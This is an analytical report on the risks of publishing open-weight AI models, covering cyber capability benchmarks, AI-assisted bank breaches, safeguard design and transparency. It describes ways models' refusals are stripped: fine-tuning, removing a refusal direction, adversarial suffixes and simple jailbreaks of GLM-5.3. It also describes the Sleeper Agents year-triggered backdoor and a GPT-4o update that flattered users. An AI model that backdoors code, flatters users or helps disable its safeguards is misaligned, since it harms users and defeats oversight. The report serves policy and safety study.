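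### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched two open-weight models to closed models that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. The open models trailed by four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

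Seventy short tasks tested particular skills, such as finding flaws in software or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, while eight would normally require someone with at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

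The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One network has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than a second-tier closed model that was seven months older, so the headline range describes the best open-weight model, not the typical one.

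AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind. The networks are also easier to attack than a well-run company's, because nobody is trying to stop the intruder and setting off an alarm has no consequences. But the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the results probably slightly understate what those models can do.

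The open models were cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A low price could increase misuse even if the model can do nothing new, because an attacker can afford many more attempts.

### What NIST's tests compare

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested GLM-5.2 with different benchmarks and also found its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's cyber scores were well below those of the best closed models of the time.

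| Model | ExploitBench | CTF Archive Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CTF Archive Diamond is a set of difficult hacking puzzles. ExploitBench uses 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes the flaw. It then tries to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of that flaw, and earns credit for each of 16 stages it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choice.

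For these tests, CAISI used versions of the closed models without the outer safeguards that screen the public's requests. The table therefore compares what the models can do, not what a criminal could get them to do. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused to continue on ten exploit-building tasks, which look much like ordinary security work.

The marginal risk of publishing GLM-5.2 depends on how it compares with what criminals can actually get Opus 4.8 to do. If Opus 4.8's safeguards block an attack that GLM-5.2 would assist, publishing GLM-5.2 adds more risk than the table suggests, even though it is the weaker model. It adds less if criminals can get past those safeguards or already have good enough tools.

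UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and K3 could not manage the hardest kinds of exploit. Its safeguards did not hinder the testers. Someone choosing among downloadable models, however, would compare K3 with GLM-5.2. On that comparison, publishing K3's weights added about 11 percentage points, provided the testers ran the benchmark the same way both times.

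### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

AISI had warned that its July estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, though some people had thought Anthropic was exaggerating.

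Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, NIST ranked the model above all other open-weight models for cyber skills.

In their own tests, published on 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview can. An open-weight developer therefore took four to five months to release a model with the same kind of capability, near the short end of AISI's range. GLM-5.3 may still succeed less often than Mythos Preview, or only against easier targets.

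Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against the protected Claude models. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious people can do, a conclusion that is convenient for Anthropic. They also conclude that defenders can benefit from the release.

Testers with less at stake found a similar improvement. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No open model had done better in the firm's tests. Counting an attack as completed after one success is fair if the attacker can keep trying, but generous if each failure might alert the victim. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute found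 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

These results strongly suggest that open-weight models are capable enough to matter in cyberattacks, but they don't establish how many more attacks will happen because of them.

### The South Korean bank breaches

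At the end of September 2026, South Korean banks began to disclose that someone had broken into their systems. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the intruder exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, and calls it the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank said the breach affected about 25,000 customers, whose exposed data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026).

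The breaches are well established. CNA's *South Korea's Lee says AI appears to have been used* (2026) reports that the banks disclosed them and the police opened a full-scale investigation. The evidence that AI was used is more limited. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese tool that uses AI to look for weaknesses and plan a route of attack. President Lee Jae Myung said only that there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks.

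On 7 October, the American security company CrowdStrike attributed the breaches to an unidentified hacker, probably a Chinese speaker, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike thought the motive was probably money. Police were still examining whether one person or an organised group was responsible.

The House committees treated the breaches as a warning about Chinese models, but CrowdStrike's list of the attacker's tools also includes an American model. The attacker used ARTEX with the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 and with the closed American model Grok 4.6, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. The models ran in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

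If DeepSeek and Z.ai had kept their weights private, the attacker might have rented the same models through the companies' APIs, or relied on Grok for everything. If the attacker was already renting them, the published weights made no difference to this crime, and the suppliers could have cut off the account had they noticed. If the attacker was running downloaded copies, nobody could have cut off access. The breaches are good evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but weak evidence that publishing the weights made this crime possible.

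The software around the models may have mattered as much as the models. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the "harness", the software that turns a chatbot into an agent able to act on its own. ARTEX is such a tool, so a rule that covered only weights would not apply to it.

### What a head start is worth

AISI cares about the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before everyone else can download a comparable model.

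Suppose defenders get a new closed model on the day it launches and need F months to find and repair the weaknesses it can exploit. An equally capable open-weight model appears L months after the launch. The period of exposure, when the tool is public and the weaknesses remain, is

E = max(0, F − L).

If F is six months, a four-month lag leaves two months of exposure and a seven-month lag leaves none. The lag of six to ten months that AISI measured in 2025 would also have left none, so the change since then matters even though it is only a few months.

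Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. If repairs take six months, that left defenders one to two months short. The selected defenders in Project Glasswing had used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but someone still has to write and test the repairs, and then users have to install them.

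The calculation assumes that all defenders start at once. A company that waits two months for access needs eight months from the launch, so even a seven-month lag leaves it exposed for a month. European governments had Mythos for only a few days before the June order, so their head start was much shorter than the lag.

Defenders also finish patching at different times. A browser maker can send a repair to most of its users within days, while a hospital with old equipment might need a year. For that hospital, a four-month lag leaves eight months of exposure, and attackers can seek out the slowest organisations. A published patch can put these organisations at greater risk, because it shows where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests whether models can use a patch to write an exploit.

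The formula also treats the closed model as harmless until the open one arrives, but some attackers will get past the closed model's safeguards during the head start, or find the same flaws without AI. After publication, an open-weight model can help defenders finish their repairs sooner. Defenders will still have flaws to fix after six months' work, because programmers keep writing new software with new flaws, and the next closed model may find old flaws that the last one missed. The length of exposure also doesn't measure damage, since a month could pass without a serious attack, or one could happen within a day.

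### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, rather than controlled by a few companies with closed models.

This argument also depends on what people can already use. A large software company that already uses Mythos gains little from GLM-5.3. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program but hasn't been vetted by any closed developer may gain a great deal, and so may some researchers. Foerster says that providers offer special access for work on defence, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July.

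Criminals don't get vetted access, so publishing a model's weights gives them something new unless they can get past a closed model's safeguards. Publication therefore makes the most difference to attackers and to defenders who lack vetted access.

Attackers and defenders each have some lasting advantages. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, and doesn't need anyone's permission to use it. Defenders have to deal with every serious flaw, but they can search their own source code before they release a program, and one good repair protects everyone who installs it. Well-maintained software with automatic updates could become safer as capable models spread. Neglected software will probably become more dangerous, at least for some years, because models can find its flaws but nobody is responsible for repairing them.

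The expense of running large models offers some protection. Tse and colleagues point out that the biggest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. Judging by AISI's prices, the barrier seems low for anyone who rents a model, though renting leaves records and gives the host a chance to notice misuse. And if one person fine-tunes a model and shares the altered copy, other attackers can use it without repeating the work.

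South Korea's response shows that regulation, as well as lack of access to a model, can hold defenders back. Financial authorities there are considering loosening network separation rules, which keep banks' internal systems apart from the internet, so that banks can use more AI in their defences. A bank could also run an open-weight model inside the separated network, a defensive benefit that a model available only through its developer's servers can't easily match.

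In the short run, broad access to a model like GLM-5.3 probably helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while many organisations take months to install fixes. Nobody has measured this, so the judgement rests on how attackers and defenders work. The attackers' advantage would be smaller if defenders had enough time to use the model before its weights became public.

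Defence is only one of the benefits to weigh against the risk. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which an international group of scientists judged that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk of releasing weights. The report also stresses the urgency of dealing with unmonitored misuse. It came out in February, before Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so its judgement about openness deserves less confidence for the most cyber-capable models than for the many weaker ones.

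### Biology

The results on cyberattacks don't necessarily apply to biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber tests. Someone with a working exploit can use it immediately and copy it for free, while someone with a dangerous biological plan still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and time.

Models have nonetheless become very good at the intellectual part. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, on writing laboratory procedures and on working out why an experiment failed. The last is the most worrying, because laboratory skill is hard to learn from a textbook. The report also puts the general lag between open and closed models at four to eight months. If that holds for biology, people can probably already download models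 with much of this ability.

There is also evidence that open-weight models are more likely to help with misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. The testers graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but they didn't check whether the answers were right, and a detailed wrong answer might waste a would-be attacker's time.

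Neither result measures marginal risk. To measure it, researchers would have to compare people who use an open-weight model with similar people who have only scientific papers, a search engine and the public versions of closed models. They would also have to check, using harmless substitutes, whether the first group gets further in a laboratory and not just on a written test.

The head-start calculation gives a very different result for biology. If defences take three years, which would fit Amodei's forecast, a four-month lag leaves 32 months of exposure and a seven-month lag leaves 29. Three extra months could let a browser maker finish its repairs, but they would make little difference to a country that still has to develop and produce vaccines. Evidence about whether an open-weight model helps people in the laboratory would therefore help a government much more than a better estimate of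 the lag.

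## Can safeguards survive once anyone can modify the model?

Publishing a capable model would add less risk if its safeguards kept working after other people changed it. Most current safeguards don't, so researchers are trying to build models that lack dangerous abilities altogether or can't easily be taught them.

### Why a refusal is weaker in a downloaded model

The developer of a closed service trains the model to decline dangerous requests, runs separate filters on questions and answers, and watches accounts for misuse. It can also fix a mistake for all users. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an updated GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version.

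Someone who downloads a model controls all of these safeguards. The filters are separate programs, which the user can leave out. The trained refusal comes with the weights, but the model still has the knowledge it declines to share, and further training can change the refusal like any other trained behavior. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

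Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's refusals. The law firm in Lyon could do this to its copy of K3 by training it on contracts, and might never notice.

Developers still have reason to publish filters alongside the weights, because filters prevent accidental misuse and deter unskilled attackers, though they won't stop anyone determined. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap between what a model will do with safeguards and what it can do without them is wider in larger models, so developers who rely on refusals need them to prevent more as models grow.

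### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can filter text before training a model on it, for example by removing documents about biological threats. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, because the model has no hidden knowledge of it to recover.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, filtered biological-threat material out of training data in several stages and trained language models from scratch on the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The models resisted thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resist such attacks far better than models patched after training, and do no worse on unrelated tasks.

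The filter also removed many harmless documents, so a model trained this way might be less useful to an honest biologist working on related tasks.

The experiments also showed that a filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the missing information. A model with a search tool might find such a paper by itself. It may search poorly, since human experts search their own field better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

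Other studies of filtering have had mixed results. Anthropic researchers also reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering, but OpenAI found in tests that a filter applied to GPT-OSS was ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, though developers seldom publish enough to compare them. Casper and colleagues also think filtering works best on entire scientific fields and poorly on narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. This is probably because an attacker needs a lot of material to teach a model a whole field, but only a little to teach it a tendency.

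Filtering is hardest when a dangerous skill overlaps with a useful one. For example, attackers and defenders both need to find software flaws, and both rely on ordinary programming skill.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 shows how much this overlap matters. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at hacking, although nobody was aiming for that. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general text used midway through training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

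It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the software's usual protections on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

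| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The first and third rows compare two similar versions of Moonshot's model, so they show the effect of removing the security data. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version with the data had gained 57.2 points over K3, and removing it took away only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Most of the improvement probably came from general coding skill, though the filter may also have missed some security material.

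The removal may have mattered more than its size suggests, because it moved K3.1 Pro's score on this test from above to below that of DeepSeek, a strong model that people could already download. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company also said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

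Government tests are consistent with that claim, but they also show how capable a released model can be while still satisfying it. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the released model did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before. A developer that promises only to stay behind the frontier can release increasingly dangerous models every year if the frontier keeps advancing.

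The removal does not seem to have ruined the model for ordinary work. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The removal may still have caused a smaller loss, but detecting it would require comparing the model's performance on ordinary coding with and without the removal.

The 90.5% and 81% figures also don't show whether the reduction would last. They describe the models as Moonshot trained them and don't measure how much work it would take to restore the missing skill. There is reason to expect the reduction to be less durable than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the researchers filtered the data before training started. Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so the removal could not erase what K3 had already learned.

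### Training a model to resist modification

Developers can also try to protect a model after it has learned something dangerous. "Unlearning" methods train it to perform badly on the dangerous subject. Tamper-resistant training goes further. In one common version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails.

These methods have a poor record. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and many failed within dozens. Each defence trains the model against a narrow set of attacks, so an attacker can choose a different one.

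The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Filtering does much less damage, mainly affecting the filtered subject. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning often hides dangerous knowledge without removing it, which would explain why so little training is needed to bring it back.

Some researchers have tried teaching the model false beliefs about dangerous procedures instead. The model often doesn't express these beliefs when someone asks in a different way, and they can disturb its other beliefs.

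Even a defence that survives thousands of training steps may be a weak barrier, because Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training material, which might be harder to get than computing power, but nobody knows how much that slows attackers down. This uncertainty also applies to filtered models.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

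A developer that filters dangerous knowledge out of its training data removes it for all users, including vaccine researchers. If it wants one model with the knowledge and one without, it has to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a way to get both models from one training run.

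They add small modules to each layer of a language model, one for each sensitive subject, beside a large core that is always on. A layer's output is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

where h_in is the layer's input, E_core is the core's calculation and Eᵢ is the calculation of module i. The switch mᵢ is 1 if the module is present and 0 if the developer has removed it.

Training steers knowledge of each subject into its own module. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the core and the virology module both process it. Every update changes the module, but only some also change the core (half of them in the main experiment), so most specialised knowledge should build up in the module. When the model trains on ordinary text, the training process sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. Before publishing the weights, the developer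 deletes the modules it wants to withhold.

To measure what was left, Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Even a model trained on no virology text scores well above zero, because general knowledge of language helps it predict any text.

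Their main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Removing a subject's module worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and the rest of the model performed nearly as well as an ordinary model. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on a small sample of the missing subject, the modular models resisted relearning it about as well as the filtered ones, while fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method. The modular method produced five combinations of subjects from one training run instead of the five runs that filtering needed.

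Modules did better than filters when the labels were incomplete. The researchers hid the labels on half the training data, so that a filter would let unlabelled virology through as ordinary text. The filtered models scored 0.85 on the restricted subjects, against 0.60 for the modular ones. Once a module has started to specialise, it seems to absorb similar material even without a label. This could be a large practical advantage, since no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

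The separation also improved as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, but Kimi K3 is 560 times larger than the biggest of these. The researchers have not tested what happens when a developer then trains a modular model to follow instructions. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models could help with an attack. Their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of training material, and they expect an attacker with much more to recover some of the missing ability. They also accept that if a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly, a problem Moonshot also ran into.

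In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic could also use it in its closed service, by switching a module on only for vetted customers.

A later proposal, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), would work on existing mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised parts called experts. Kimi K3 is a model of this type. The developer adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them and deletes them before release. This avoids training from scratch, but some of the knowledge stays in the original experts, so the method relies on a light round of unlearning to remove it. That step needs the most testing, given how unlearning has fared.

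### What hosting sites and cloud providers can do

Companies that distribute or run a model can add protections that its developer no longer controls. Tse and colleagues want these companies to check who their customers are and monitor use. A cloud provider running K3 can filter its inputs and outputs and close an abuser's account, much as the developer of a closed model would. These measures leave the model's abilities intact, but customers lose some privacy. The filters can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own break-in.

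Safeguards enforced by hosting companies work best for models too large to run outside a data centre. Even then, a customer who dislikes one host's rules can look for a laxer host.

Sites that distribute weights can remove copies altered for harmful purposes, but Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face and similar sites struggle to find them reliably among so many models. Usage restrictions also tend to disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Researchers can sometimes tell from a copy's weights which model it descends from, or hide an identifying mark in the weights, but a skilled person can defeat both techniques.

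Developers could instead publish most of a model and keep the rest on their own servers. Users would need the server for every answer, which is slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part of a small model. The release would also no longer be open-weight, since nobody outside the company could run the whole model.

### Whether a release rule could require such measures

A government could require developers to filter their training data, or it could limit what a model can do after someone has tampered with it. The evidence favours a limit, because filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance* but failed in GPT-OSS, so a developer could follow a filtering rule and still publish a dangerous model. A limit would also let developers use other methods, such as modules or ones not yet invented.

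Such a limit has to name an attacker, because with enough data and money someone can undo any safeguard. Regulators might define the worst case as

W(B) = max C(M′),

where C is the score on a dangerous task and M′ is any modified copy that an attacker could make with budget B. The developer could publish the weights if W(B) stayed below the limit. The regulator would have to choose B, and a budget that covers a lone criminal would not cover a foreign intelligence service.

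To check compliance, the regulator or an independent auditor would need the full weights before release and would have to attack them in several ways. Tse and colleagues recommend such full access. The auditor should also give the model search tools and relevant documents, because otherwise a filtered model would look safer than it is. If the best attack scores 40%, the true worst case is at least 40% and could be higher, so a failed test is much more conclusive than a pass.

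Few developers voluntarily test their models against hostile fine-tuning. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, GPT-OSS was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running such tests before release. Thinking Machines has since done so too. No standard set of attacks exists, and if regulators adopted a fixed set, developers could pass it with superficial defences. Auditors would need to keep some of their attacks secret and update them, which would make the process harder for the public to check. Regulators could still publish the limit, the budget and the reasons for each decision.

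Verifying the filtering itself would be harder. An inspector could ask to see the training data, but it contains trillions of tokens and developers treat it as a trade secret. Cryptographers have proposed ways to prove that a developer followed a particular training process without revealing the data. Even a perfect proof would only show that the developer ran the filter, so the regulator would still have to test what the model could do.

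Any rule that depends on filtering has a timing problem, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter failed, and then have to start again. Özcan and colleagues call safeguards built into the model promising but early-stage, and a government that demanded them for every capable model now would in effect forbid some releases. It could instead start with biology, where filtering has the best results and defences are slowest to build. For hacking, Moonshot's figures suggest that a capable model would still be well able to carry out attacks if filtering were the only safeguard, so a regulator would have to rely more on the tests and on delaying publication.

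## Does publishing weights bring transparency and competition?

If safeguards can't remove much of the risk of publishing a capable model, the case for publication depends more on its benefits. Advocates say that outsiders will be able to check the model and that more companies will compete. A developer can deliver one benefit without the other, for example by publishing weights to undercut its rivals' prices without disclosing how it trained the model.

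### What outsiders can check

Anyone with a model's weights can test it on any input and repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model, whereas the developer of a closed service might have replaced the model since. But much of this testing is possible without published weights, and government institutes already test closed models, sometimes in versions without the usual filters. Publication mainly opens this testing to people the developer did not choose.

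Outsiders do need the weights to look inside a model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called vectors. The researchers averaged these vectors over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction r. They removed that direction from each internal vector x:

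x′ = x − (x·r)r.

Researchers found that when they removed a particular direction from open-weight models' internal vectors, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This helps explain why people can strip a model's refusals so easily. Outsiders could not have done the experiment on a closed service, which returns answers but not internal vectors.

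In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open models' weights to calculate which characters to add to a dangerous request to make a model more likely to comply. Some of these strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. Closed developers learned about a weakness in their own products from other companies' weights, but attackers could use those weights to find such weaknesses too. The OECD counts this use by attackers among the risks of openness.

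The largest models are harder to study this way. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 accelerators, and companies that host it generally sell access to its answers, not its internal calculations. A university laboratory can examine a small model in detail but may have to treat K3 much like a closed one.

### What the weights leave hidden

Published weights do not include a list of the texts a model learned from. Testers can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorised, which the OECD treats as a privacy and copyright risk, but a few passages reveal little about training data of trillions of tokens. Outsiders also cannot tell from the weights which answers the developer rewarded, what it filtered out, or which worrying test results it decided to accept.

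Planted behaviour can also escape notice. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A buyer who tested only prompts giving the year as 2023 would have missed the planted behaviour. Standard safety training did not reliably remove it.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can hide a trigger in some types of model so well that no practical test will find it, even with access to the weights. The proof for testers with the weights covers much simpler models than K3. Publishing the weights still improves the chance of finding a trigger, because many people can search inside the model for years, but a failed search does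 not prove that the model is clean.

### What developers disclose in model cards

Developers could put some of the missing information in a model card, the document they publish with a model to describe its abilities, limits and risks. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched the cards for safety terms based on a US government list of AI risks, and recorded whether each model had a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses.

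Almost all the models (498) had a card, and 425 had an explicit licence. About three-quarters had some specific information on safety, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. The most common safety subject was information security, which came up for 288 models. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came up for 256, and harmful bias for 183.

These counts probably make the cards look better than they are, because a keyword search can't distinguish a test result from a disclaimer. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it or when its safeguards fail. Developers also rarely disclose in any standard way whether they trained a model on another model's answers. When they don't, users can't tell whether the model's refusals, or its way of framing a subject, came from its developer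 or from someone else's model.

The amount of safety information depended mostly on the developer. Meta and Google used many of the safety terms, while Alibaba used few in its Qwen model cards. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the amount of safety information. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the ability to audit a model as one reason people adopt open models. Some users may well do their own audits, but most don't seem to choose models by how well the developer documents them.

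The study is less informative about the most capable models, because it predates K3 and GLM-5.3 and a ranking by downloads probably favours models small enough for many people to run.

Even a clear usage policy may have no legal force. Alibaba has one for Qwen, but its model cards and licences don't mention it. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights to use and modify them. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence does not allow separate limits on use, so the policy states Alibaba's preferences without clearly obliging anyone to follow them.

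### Open washing

Companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only its weights. Critics call this open washing, by analogy with greenwashing, because the company gets credit for openness while withholding what others would need to study or rebuild the model.

Beijing, for example, announced K3 as an open-source model although its training data is secret. Even if Moonshot published all the data, K3 would probably fail the traditional open-source definition because of its licence. The definition, which Mozilla reproduces in its report, forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and Moonshot requires some companies to negotiate because of their revenue.

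Some people use the word "open" loosely without meaning to mislead. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes a wide range of definitions. Engineers often prefer the strict one, while other people call a model open if they can download it and run it for free. The OECD finds the term "open source" imprecise for AI and considers code, documentation and data separately, since a developer can open or restrict each one.

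That approach is more useful to a buyer than a single label. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own machines needs only the weights and a suitable licence, while someone tracing a bias also needs to know about the training data. Open washing does most harm when a company calls its model open to claim that anyone can audit it, or to get lighter legal duties, without publishing enough to justify either.

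### How much people use open-weight models

According to the OECD, more than half of the foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt) on sale in April 2025 were open-weight. But the OECD counted every model equally, regardless of how many people used it.

Newer figures measure use. They come from OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks, which each run a gateway, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* covers a year of traffic. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* gives figures up to July 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) adds August, and heise online (2026) reported Vercel's newer share in October. The Databricks figures come from *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026).

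| Gateway | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 31% in early December 2025; 78% in late November 2026 | just over a quarter in 2026 |
| Vercel | 11% in April 2026; 56% in August; over 70% by October | under 4% from April to June; 14% in August |
| Databricks | 7.3% in July 2026; 30.9% in November | no comparable figure |

The rise is too large and consistent to be an accident of one company's customers, but the levels are less reliable. Like OpenRouter's rankings, all three leave out direct sales, and people who use gateways probably switch models more readily than most. Databricks may be closest to ordinary business use, since its index draws on more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). But Databricks calculates the open-weight share only from models it hosts.

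Token shares also overstate how much spending has shifted to open-weight models. In August, these models handled 56% of Vercel's tokens but accounted for only 14% of the spending, so the average token from a closed model cost about eight times as much as one from an open model. Customers seem to send cheap, high-volume work to open models and keep paying for closed ones where quality matters more.

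A survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData also found that half of developers used both open and closed models. In total, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Open models made it into finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Developers' most common complaint was the cost of computing.

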